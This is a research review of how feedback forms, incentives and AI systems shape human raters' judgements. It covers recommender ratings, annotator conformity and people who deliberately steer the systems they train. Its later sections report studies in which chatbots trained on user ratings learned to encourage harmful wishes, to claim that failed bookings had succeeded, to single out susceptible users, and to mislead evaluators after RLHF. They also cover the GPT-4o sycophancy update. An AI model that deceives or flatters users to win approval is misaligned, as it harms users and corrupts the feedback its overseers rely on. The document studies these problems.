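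The analysis also uses only a selected part of the data. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and Dandekar and colleagues randomly dropped eight of those to leave 46 in each group. They then used only answers given with extremely high confidence to remove careless responses, but this also leaves out raters who were honestly unsure.

This looks more like a change in judgement than a change in reporting. The participants presumably all wanted a car that drives well, but they had different ideas of what this car could do. Their written comments after the videos fit this explanation, since those who had seen the crash described the car's abilities less favourably.

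Dandekar and colleagues ran a simulation in which they varied how often an agent made random moves and how often the simulated rater thought it did. Accurate beliefs produced the best training data at three of the four noise levels. When half of the agent's moves were random, a rater who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a rater who assumed perfect control. But when only a tenth were random, the rater who assumed perfect control did better, at 3.11 compared with 1.47.

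Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters what the current system does before asking for their preferences. They say this becomes manipulation if the examples are unrepresentative. A company that showed raters only its chatbot's best work would also change their beliefs, but would make them less accurate.

### Displayed scores and first votes

The film site in the earlier example displayed a predicted rating, and its users' ratings moved towards it. *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley et al., 2003) reports evidence of this effect from experiments in which MovieLens, a real film site, sometimes displayed false predictions. When users re-rated films, their ratings tended to move towards the displayed number, and some changed from negative to positive. The films had not changed, so their quality can't explain the shift.

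In another experiment, users rated films for the first time. Some saw predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered, while a control group saw the system's real predictions. Users again tended to rate towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate. Innovations Report adds that users were less satisfied when the predictions were inaccurate. They apparently sensed that something was wrong with the system but were still influenced by it.

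Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, warn that a displayed recommendation can distort the rating people give even after they have used the product, and so contaminate the data the recommender is later trained on. The ratings alone don't show whether people's judgement changed or only what they reported. A user may remember a film as better because the site predicted four stars, or may just find four stars a convenient answer.

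Other people's votes can have a similar influence. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor planted votes on comments at a news site. According to MIT News, the site worked much like Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. As soon as comments appeared, the researchers gave some a fake up-vote and some a fake down-vote, and left the rest as controls.

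A fake up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final scores by 25% on average. A fake down-vote had no such lasting effect, because later readers corrected it. The fake votes were assigned at random, so good comments were no more likely than bad ones to receive a fake up-vote, which is strong evidence that the first vote caused the difference.

Muchnik and colleagues found that the effect came from both changed opinions and higher turnout. Turnout matters because people on the site voted up more often than down. Suppose 80% of votes are up-votes, and a planted vote attracts ten extra voters. On average they cast eight votes up and two down, which adds six points to the comment's score without anyone changing their mind. This part of the effect is a change in who votes, so a company correcting for it would need to know how many people voted as well as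 the final score.

### Public ratings and the pressure to be kind

People may also hold back an honest answer when somebody else will see it or be harmed by it. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) studied an online labour market where employers rate the workers they hire. Public ratings rose over the years by more than improvements in the work seemed to explain. They argue that employers don't want to harm a worker's prospects, and that the pressure to rate highly grows as ratings rise. When most workers have five stars, a four-star rating looks like a complaint, so employers who want to be kind give five.

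The market also collected private ratings, which did not affect the worker's public record and were more candid. When the market began to use them in scores that future employers could see, these ratings started to rise as well. The timing is good evidence that employers changed what they reported, since they had no obvious reason to start liking their workers' output more at that moment.

The pressure to rate generously should be weaker for chatbots, because a thumbs-down doesn't make a person lose their next job. A chatbot can still seem friendly enough that a low rating feels rude. Separately, some users may think about how their answers will train it. The labour market is a closer parallel to a support chat in which customers can't tell whether they are rating the company's software or a human employee.

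### When to ask, and whom

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day. It solves the user's problem in 600 of them, and 80% of those users would approve. It fails in the other 400, and 30% of those users would approve. If the company asks everyone and everyone answers, the approval rate is 60%.

Now suppose the company asks for a rating only after the user has typed "thanks". Users do this in 300 of the successful conversations and 20 of the failures. If they approve at the same rates as other users, 246 of the 320 ratings are positive, or 77%. The chatbot is no better and nobody has changed their mind, so the whole rise comes from a change in which conversations get rated. The chatbot also has less chance to learn from its failures, which make up 40% of the conversations but only about 6% of the ratings.

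A company could arrive at this form without anyone planning to hide failures. Product teams routinely show two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and keep the one with the better result. If they judge the versions by approval rate, they will tend to keep any change that raises it, including asking for feedback later, wording the question more warmly or adding a step before a user can complain. Each decision would look reasonable on its own, but twelve such changes in a year, each adding one percentage point, would raise approval by 12 points.

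This resembles population-based training, in which copying the best-scoring learners revealed an incentive that each learner's own training had hidden. Here the company selects forms, and the chatbot then trains on the ratings they produce. If a chatbot can also affect when the request for a rating appears, it may learn to exploit the form during training. For example, if the request follows the word "thanks", a chatbot could earn more ratings from satisfied users by ending successful replies with a cheerful offer of further help. Meta's chatbot came close to this when it learned to say goodbye warmly and so collected hearts.

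Companies test their feedback forms and choose whom to ask. In 2017, Netflix replaced its five-star scale with thumbs up and down after tests in which people rated far more often with thumbs. Netflix wanted more ratings, but the same kind of test could be used to get higher ones. Google forbids local businesses to ask only their satisfied customers for reviews, a practice known as review gating. These examples make it plausible that the same could happen with chatbots, though neither involves a company that trained a chatbot on the ratings it gained.

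### Better measurement or manufactured agreement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see a form's influence on raters as an opportunity. No form is neutral, and even the question "Which path do you prefer?" leaves people to decide whether to judge the outcome or the decisions that led to it. If raters decide differently, the algorithm receives a mixture of judgments that no single model describes. A form that tells raters what to judge is similar to a school's marking guide for examiners, which few people would call manipulation.

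This reading fits the results of most of their experiments. Algorithms trained on the influenced answers usually recovered scoring rules that led to better driving than those learned from the control group's answers. This was true even for people trained in regret who then switched to the spaceship game, although their answers were no closer to the regret model. The researchers judged these comparisons by eye from graphs and did not test them statistically.

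The less favourable reading is that the form leads people to give answers that fit the algorithm's assumptions. A developer who sees the preference model fit the data better might conclude that the system now captures what people want, when people have only learned to answer as the model predicts. This concern is greatest if raters follow a rule they don't believe in, as many of those trained in partial return seem to have done.

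That group's results are also a reason for caution about using fit as a measure of success. Training raised its agreement with partial return from 54% to 76%, but the scoring rules learned from its answers produced worse driving than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of the partial return model. If two drives have the same number of moves, adding two points to every move leaves the difference between their scores unchanged, so comparing them can't rule out scoring rules that include the extra points. But under those rules, a move that should lose one point earns one instead, and the van scores highest by driving around forever. Only comparisons between drives of different lengths can expose the error, and just 72 of the 500 pairs included a drive that ended early.

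The researchers could detect the failure because they had written the scoring rules themselves. A company collecting opinions about a chatbot has no such rules to check against, so it would have seen only that its raters now agreed more with its model.

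## How people answer when they know a system is learning from them

In the delivery-van experiments, people changed their answers because the researchers had taught them a rule. People who know a system will learn from them may also change their answers for their own reasons. For example, a user may want a different feed next week, and a paid annotator may want to keep her job.

### Turning down money to train an AI

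*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game to study how people answer when they know a system is learning from them. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

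Treiman and colleagues ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Participants accepted or rejected offers, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make offers. Those participants rejected more unfair offers than those who were told nothing about training.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two earlier experiments in which the same researchers found this effect. Each person played 24 rounds of splitting $10, half with a human partner and half with an AI. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. People in the training group saw a webcam icon and a reminder that the AI would learn from their response.

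In the first experiment, 110 people believed they were training an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 formed a control group. The training group accepted fewer unfair offers (p = 0.01), a gap of roughly a third of a standard deviation, estimated from the test statistic. The groups did not differ significantly on fair offers. People in the training group had a selfish reason to reject low offers, though, because a fairer AI would earn them more when they came back.

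The second experiment removed that reason for some participants. Of 335 people, 127 expected to meet the AI later, 107 expected that only other people would meet it, and 101 were controls. Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the controls, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Both also accepted fewer of the offers classed as fair, probably because of the $4 offers.

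People do this even when they gain nothing from it, and they may not be doing it to help others either. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, describes another version of the study in which no participant would ever meet the AI, and the results were much the same. Perhaps people want an AI to be fair to whoever it deals with, or perhaps being told about training just makes them think about fairness.

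Participants in the two 2023 experiments also gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $2 offer cost them ten cents if the computer chose that round, or less than half a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if rejecting an offer cost a day's wages.

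The researchers later removed the webcam icon, which might have made people feel watched, and still found the effect, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The type of partner can't explain the result either, because both groups played equally often with humans and AI. Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of partner in 2023, but other studies have. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five experimental games when their partner was an AI.

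### Habit, intuition and calculation

When participants in the 2024 study returned two or three days later to play again, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

People may have kept rejecting low offers out of habit, though it would be surprising for a habit to form in about five minutes. They may also have remembered rejecting low offers and wanted to be consistent. The persistence doesn't show that their preferences changed, since people can keep doing something merely out of habit. Whatever the explanation, a company can't assume that people will give their ordinary answers as soon as it stops mentioning training.

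When people reject a low offer while training an AI to make proposals, it is unclear whether they are reacting in anger or carefully planning to get better offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these motives by having people train an AI to respond to proposals instead. In a follow-up session, this AI would respond to proposals from the participants themselves or from other people.

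Suppose a participant accepts every offer and the AI learns to do the same. In the follow-up session, she can offer it $2 out of $10 and keep $8. If she instead rejects every offer below $4, the AI learns to do that too, and she can keep at most $6. Accepting unfair offers would therefore earn her more money in both sessions.

In three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. But some participants may have deliberated and decided that an AI should insist on a fair share, even from them. Treiman and colleagues did not ask participants about their motives in the 2024 study, and Kool told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

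### Training a music player

People who use recommenders have a more obvious reason to plan ahead, because today's clicks affect what they see tomorrow. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, compare two kinds of user. A naive user does whatever she enjoys most at the moment. A strategic user chooses her behaviour to maximize

U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

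where Z is the item she sees at each step, B is what she does with it and U is how much she enjoys the result. She knows that her behaviour now can change the items she sees later. The user, in other words, has an optimization horizon too.

Suppose a user would get one point of enjoyment from a cat video and none from skipping it. She expects that watching it would replace her next three videos, worth two points each, with cat videos worth one each. Watching would gain her one point now and lose her three later, so she skips a video she would have liked. A recommender that treats skipping as dislike then learns that she doesn't like cats.

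Cen and colleagues tested whether people behave like this by building a music player and recruiting 750 people, then analysing data from 657 of them. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose the songs at random, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

The researchers told half the participants that the system would use their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest nothing about how it learned.

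People who believed that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who believed that listening time mattered. Those who were told nothing about what mattered fell in between, about three songs from either group. People who were promised recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who weren't, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the system more information.

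Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the results, because people who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls that the instructions never mentioned, such as pause and rewind. This argument is good but not decisive, since someone who expects a personal reward may pay more attention and click more without trying to influence the algorithm.

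Cen and colleagues found no significant sign that being told how the algorithm learns mattered more to people who would receive recommendations. We would expect such a difference if people adapt strategically to get better recommendations. The researchers suggest that participants already believed, from using other music services, that likes matter most. However, the promise of recommendations led frequent users of such services to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more among occasional users. This fits the strategic explanation, since frequent users probably have more to gain from good recommendations.

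In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described deliberately shaping their recommendations on real platforms, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have encouraged people to report it.

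Whether a listener gives a song a thumbs-up doesn't always show whether they like it. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to get more punk music. Another sometimes withholds a thumbs-up from a song they like so that similar artists won't fill their feed. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts.

Feedback meant to steer a system complicates the tests that companies use to choose between algorithms. Cen and colleagues describe a new algorithm that gets more likes because its recommendations are worse, and users press the like button to steer it towards better ones. A company that compared only the number of likes would keep the worse algorithm.

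A recommender can also learn something unintended when nobody is trying to influence what it learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) studied a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo argues that the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, which users' routine behaviour had not shown, and that the recommender then offered more of it.

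### Clicking less to keep an opinion

Some users may ignore recommendations because they don't want to be changed by them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model passive users who click on everything, users who gradually stop clicking, and adaptive users who click less only while their opinions are too far from where they started.

A reader who is firmly against a policy (−1 on a scale from −1 to 1) might use a site that keeps recommending articles in favour of it (1). With the weights from one of Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's numerical examples, the reader ends up mildly in favour, at about 0.4, if they always click. If they gradually stop clicking, they return to −1 but no longer get anything from the site.

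The adaptive reader checks her opinion after every eight recommendations. If it is 0.1 or more away from −1, she clicks on three fewer articles in the next eight. She starts by clicking on all eight, cuts back to five and then to two, and stays there. If she cares equally about enjoying articles and keeping her original opinion, she does better than the other two readers.

But she checks her opinion only after a break from clicking. According to the model's equations, her opinion rises to about 0.3 after the second click of each round, almost as far as the passive reader's, and then falls back. If she had to vote just after reading, her strategy would hardly have protected her.

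The strategy also requires the reader to notice that she has changed and remember what she used to think. That may be possible for a well-defined political opinion, but it is harder for something like a gradual loss of interest in checking a chatbot's claims. Her restraint makes the training data worse too, because she skips articles she would have enjoyed and the platform can't distinguish this from boredom.

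### Annotators scored on agreement

Paid annotators often have a more immediate reason to adjust their answers, because clients judge their work by comparing it with other people's. Suppose an annotator earns 10 cents for each comparison and another 10 cents if she agrees with the majority. She prefers a blunt reply but thinks there is a 70% chance that most raters will choose a friendlier one.

| Her answer | Chance of the bonus | Expected pay |
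|---|---|---|
| The blunt reply, which she prefers | 30% | 13 cents |
| The friendly reply, which she expects others to prefer | 70% | 17 cents |

If a rater is paid a bonus for matching other raters' answers but has no idea what they think, her own opinion may be her best guess about theirs, and the bonus does no harm. But it distorts the answers of raters who know their view is unusual, and those may be the answers a developer most needs.

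Real projects often reward workers with continued access to work rather than a bonus. *SherLIiC* (2019), a dataset about whether one statement follows from another, excluded workers who agreed with the majority less than 80% of the time. A careful worker who honestly disagreed on 25 of 100 items would have been excluded, but could have stayed by changing five of those answers to match the majority.

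Some projects screen workers by comparing their answers with ones the researchers chose in advance. For *ACORN* (2024), which collected ratings of written explanations, researchers marked the acceptable ratings for six test explanations. Of the 700 people who took the test, 201 matched at least 59% of the time and went on to a trial round. The researchers picked the final 28 from that round. Applicants also needed at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate, so they had an approval record to protect.

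A project can also keep a dissenting worker but give her answers less weight. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (2022) combines five annotators' labels of dialogues using MACE, a popular statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from their agreement with others. The annotators' agreement about topics was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which could mean that some of them were careless or that the topics were ambiguous.

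There are good reasons to check annotators' answers against other people's. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) dismissed a worker who answered much too quickly and whose labels were far from the majority's. Its entry test used seven sentences on which earlier annotators had agreed unanimously, and applicants had to get six right. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took a similar approach to a subjective task, testing annotators on four examples with very high agreement. Someone who fails a clear case has probably misunderstood the task, and a test like this puts little pressure on anyone's answers to hard cases, unlike scoring every answer against the majority.

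These projects show that annotators have an incentive to conform, but not how often they do. Measuring that would require giving the same items to two random groups and scoring only one group on agreement. In *SherLIiC*, the workers agreed unanimously on 53% of items. This may be because the items were clear, because the filter removed people who disagreed (a population change), or because some workers guessed what the majority would say (a reporting change).

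The closest evidence comes from experiments designed for other purposes. Cen and colleagues found that people use a button more when they believe an algorithm is tracking it. The raters trained in partial return applied a rule they only moderately agreed with. Annotators whose income depends on agreement probably do something similar at least some of the time, but the size of the effect is unknown.

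### Coordinated feedback

Strategic users can also act together. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

Groups can have much better motives, such as making a recommender show more of a neglected kind of content. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses this with game theory. In its model, users agree to raise their ratings of a chosen item, much as real online campaigns use extra likes and comments to promote content. Under certain conditions, a recommender judged by engagement does at least as well as it would if everyone had rated honestly, because the extra likes and comments count as engagement. A company that watches only its engagement figures may therefore have no reason to notice or resist the campaign.

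A small group can have a large effect when few people leave feedback. Meta's chatbot receives about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages. Across that many messages, fifty people who each left one extra heart would raise the total by half. Such a campaign would look like a sudden improvement in the chatbot, even though the other users had not changed their behaviour.

### Distorted data or a request

Strategic answers are errors for some purposes, but not for all. If a company wants an AI to predict which offers people will accept in ordinary bargaining, answers from people who think they are training it will make its predictions less accurate. In the article, which Government Technology republished from the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car. People who know they are training the car might drive unusually carefully, leaving it unprepared for a city like St.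 Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights.

But a company might want an AI that makes offers people consider fair. In that case, the answers people give when they don't know an AI is learning from them could mislead the company. A person who accepts $2 out of $10 shows that she prefers $2 to nothing, but she may still think the offer is unfair. If she rejects it when she knows an AI is learning, she may be telling the company how she wants the AI to behave. Similarly, the thumbs-up for the Blink-182 song was an accurate request for punk, even though it was false as a review.

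The fairness experiments support both readings. Some people rejected unfair offers even though only others would encounter the AI, and they seem to have been expressing a view about how it should treat people. The 2025 study weakens that interpretation, because people kept rejecting unfair offers even when doing so would cost them money later. If they were reacting intuitively, their answers are poor evidence of what they would think AI should do after considering the question.

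Perhaps developers should not follow every request, even a sincere one. Treiman and colleagues point out that people disagree about what is fair. Some would allocate donated kidneys by waiting time, for example, and others by age or medical urgency. Tay's users also expressed a view about what the chatbot should become.

Developers usually have a single number that combines the rater's opinion of an item with what she wants the system to recommend in future. One user may give a song a thumbs-up because she likes it, and another because she wants to hear more songs like it. The same user's thumbs-up may also change in meaning after she reads an article about how the algorithm works. A reward model trained on these ratings treats every thumbs-up as the same kind of evidence.

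## Experimental evidence that systems change their raters' judgements and preferences

People can change their answers deliberately when they know a system is learning from them, or unintentionally after weeks of reading its output. To show that training on feedback changes raters in ways that raise the system's score, researchers would need evidence that training produces behaviour that wins approval, that this behaviour changes people, and that the change makes them approve more. There is experimental evidence for the first two, but most of it comes from separate studies of different systems.

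### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what chatbots learn when trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users and rated the chatbots' replies, following the researchers' instructions. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbots to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. The starting model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all conversations.

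| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A ticket, but the booking tool failed | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | Advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
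| Political questions | Answers to politically charged questions | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbots were not significantly more harmful. One reply could flatter or deceive the user before the rating, so long horizons weren't needed.

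In the therapy setting, the researchers then had most users reward sound advice and only a minority reward encouragement of their harmful wishes. Even when the minority was just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information. It gave them that encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A chatbot can get the highest score by treating susceptible users differently. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible and favour encouragement, while the other 980 favour sound advice. Every user gives a thumbs-up to the kind of reply they favour and a thumbs-down to the other kind. Giving everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, giving everyone encouragement gets 20, and adapting to each user gets all 1,000. Adapting gains only two percentage points over giving everyone sound advice, but the score includes no penalty for it.

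Most of the simulated users never changed. Those in the therapy and political settings favoured agreement from the start, and those in the booking setting couldn't see that the tool had failed. Users changed only in the action-advice setting, where a user who followed the harmful advice had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly. The researchers wrote this sequence into the simulation and admit that it is unrealistic.

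Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users would reward harmful replies. That seems plausible, and the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn during training to identify such users. It can't show how many there are, or whether using a chatbot makes more people susceptible.

### A contested experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human evaluators on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 experienced readers hired for this task had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts,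 and the researchers did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after |
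|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model based on earlier judges of the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model based on general chatbot comparisons | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. But those programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

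In Wen and colleagues' study, RLHF changed the outputs rather than the evaluators' judgement, although they conclude that it weakens people's ability to evaluate. An evaluator who returned to the old model's answers would presumably have judged them as well as before. The training signal also came from other people's judgements or from automatic tests, not from these evaluators.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute even the more limited finding that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They found that the original study's code cut the reading passages so short that about 86 to 88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not see the passages. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance to learn to answer correctly.

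Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a reward based on general chatbot comparisons. When they supplied the full passages and used a newer model, along with some smaller changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the old, shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text was a large part of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. Wen replied that the judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either.

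The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged the model to write dense programs.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. Those tests still show that people accepted more wrong answers from one model than from another, but it is now unclear whether normal training would produce such a model. Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users, which had cited Wen and colleagues for supporting evidence from real people.

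### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is the best-documented case in which a company trained a widely used chatbot partly on its users' ratings and got a bad result. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI later said that the reward for thumbs-up ratings may have caused the problem in combination with other changes, involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Its account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes.

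The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on a small trial with users, despite its expert testers' doubts. In such trials, the company looks at users' ratings, their choices between paired replies and how much they use the chatbot.

The update's general release lasted only a few days, which left little time for anyone's standards to change. This suggests that the update appealed to tastes people already had. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, but it published no measurements of the users themselves.

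A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. After three exchanges with each, 54.6% wanted to continue with the version that agreed with them, compared with 33% in an even split. These people were more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

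So a chatbot can win people's approval within minutes by flattering them, without first changing their tastes. But many people had been using chatbots for years by 2026, and neither OpenAI's account nor this experiment can rule out the possibility that earlier products taught some of them to expect agreement.

### Judgements after one conversation

Experiments in which researchers control what people read provide better evidence of judgement change. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts where Reddit users had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

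Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

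The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. Telling people that the reply came from a human rather than an AI made no significant difference.

These people judged their own conduct differently, though that is not directly a change in how they judge chatbots. They also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, according to an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper. The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations for the higher ratings. Flattery may have convinced users that they were right, which would make replies that agreed with them seem more accurate, or users may just have enjoyed the agreement. Cheng and colleagues did not train either version of the chatbot on the participants' ratings.

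The comparison also makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from flattery. In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with Reddit users that the person was in the wrong, so some of the gap may come from this criticism persuading some people.

Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing sycophancy with neutrality. In their study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so both findings could be right, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results are a reason to expect smaller effects when sycophancy is compared with neutrality.

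In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) studied a loop in which an algorithm learned from people and then influenced others. People briefly saw a group of faces and judged whether they were, on average, more happy or more sad. They had a slight bias, answering "more sad" about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers answered "more sad" about 65% of the time.

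An algorithm can enlarge a bias in this way because it picks the answer most likely to be correct. If 53 of 100 people call an ambiguous group sad, the best single guess is "sad", and an algorithm that always picks the best guess will answer "sad" every time.

New participants then made the same judgements, saw the algorithm's answer after each one and could change their own. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" gradually rose from about 50% to 56%. Seeing other people's answers did not have this effect. In related experiments, an accurate algorithm made people's judgements more accurate.

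The experiment is clear evidence that judgements changed, because the faces had measurable expressions and the new participants came to judge them with a bias. But the algorithm learned to copy answers, not to win approval. It also learned from one group of people and influenced another, so the experiment doesn't show a system raising its score by changing its own raters.

### Preferences after weeks of use

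In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whether confiding in an AI makes people more willing to do so again. In two experiments, people said whether they would prefer to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

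A longer study with OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the study, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

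| Conversation topic | Would choose an AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group did not change, which suggests that the content of the conversations mattered and not just a month of using ChatGPT. The groups started at different levels despite random assignment, but Shi and colleagues allowed for this and still found a larger shift towards AI in the other two groups. The fall in choosing a human was significantly larger only in the personal group, and most people in every group would still choose a human.

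This may be largely a change in judgement, though Shi and colleagues call it a change in preference. In the shorter experiments, people rated an AI's emotional support more highly after talking to one. Those who had originally chosen a human came to expect as much support from an AI as those who had chosen an AI expected before talking to one. Someone who always wanted sympathetic advice and discovers that a chatbot can give it still wants the same thing, but has changed her opinion of where to get it.

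In the same experiments, people rated AI support above human support only if they had wanted to talk to an AI in the first place. When the researchers had a language model score the AI's replies for empathy, it found no difference between replies to people who had wanted an AI and those to people who hadn't. A chatbot's average rating could therefore rise if people who prefer a human stopped confiding in it, even if its replies became no more empathetic.

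Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether sycophancy increases the shift towards AI. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. Most people were more inclined to take such problems to friends and family than to the chatbot, but on a seven-point scale the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

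People given the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. This drop looks more like a change in preferences, or at least in what people expect from a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues found that it was related to how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as their friends and family did. Both effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

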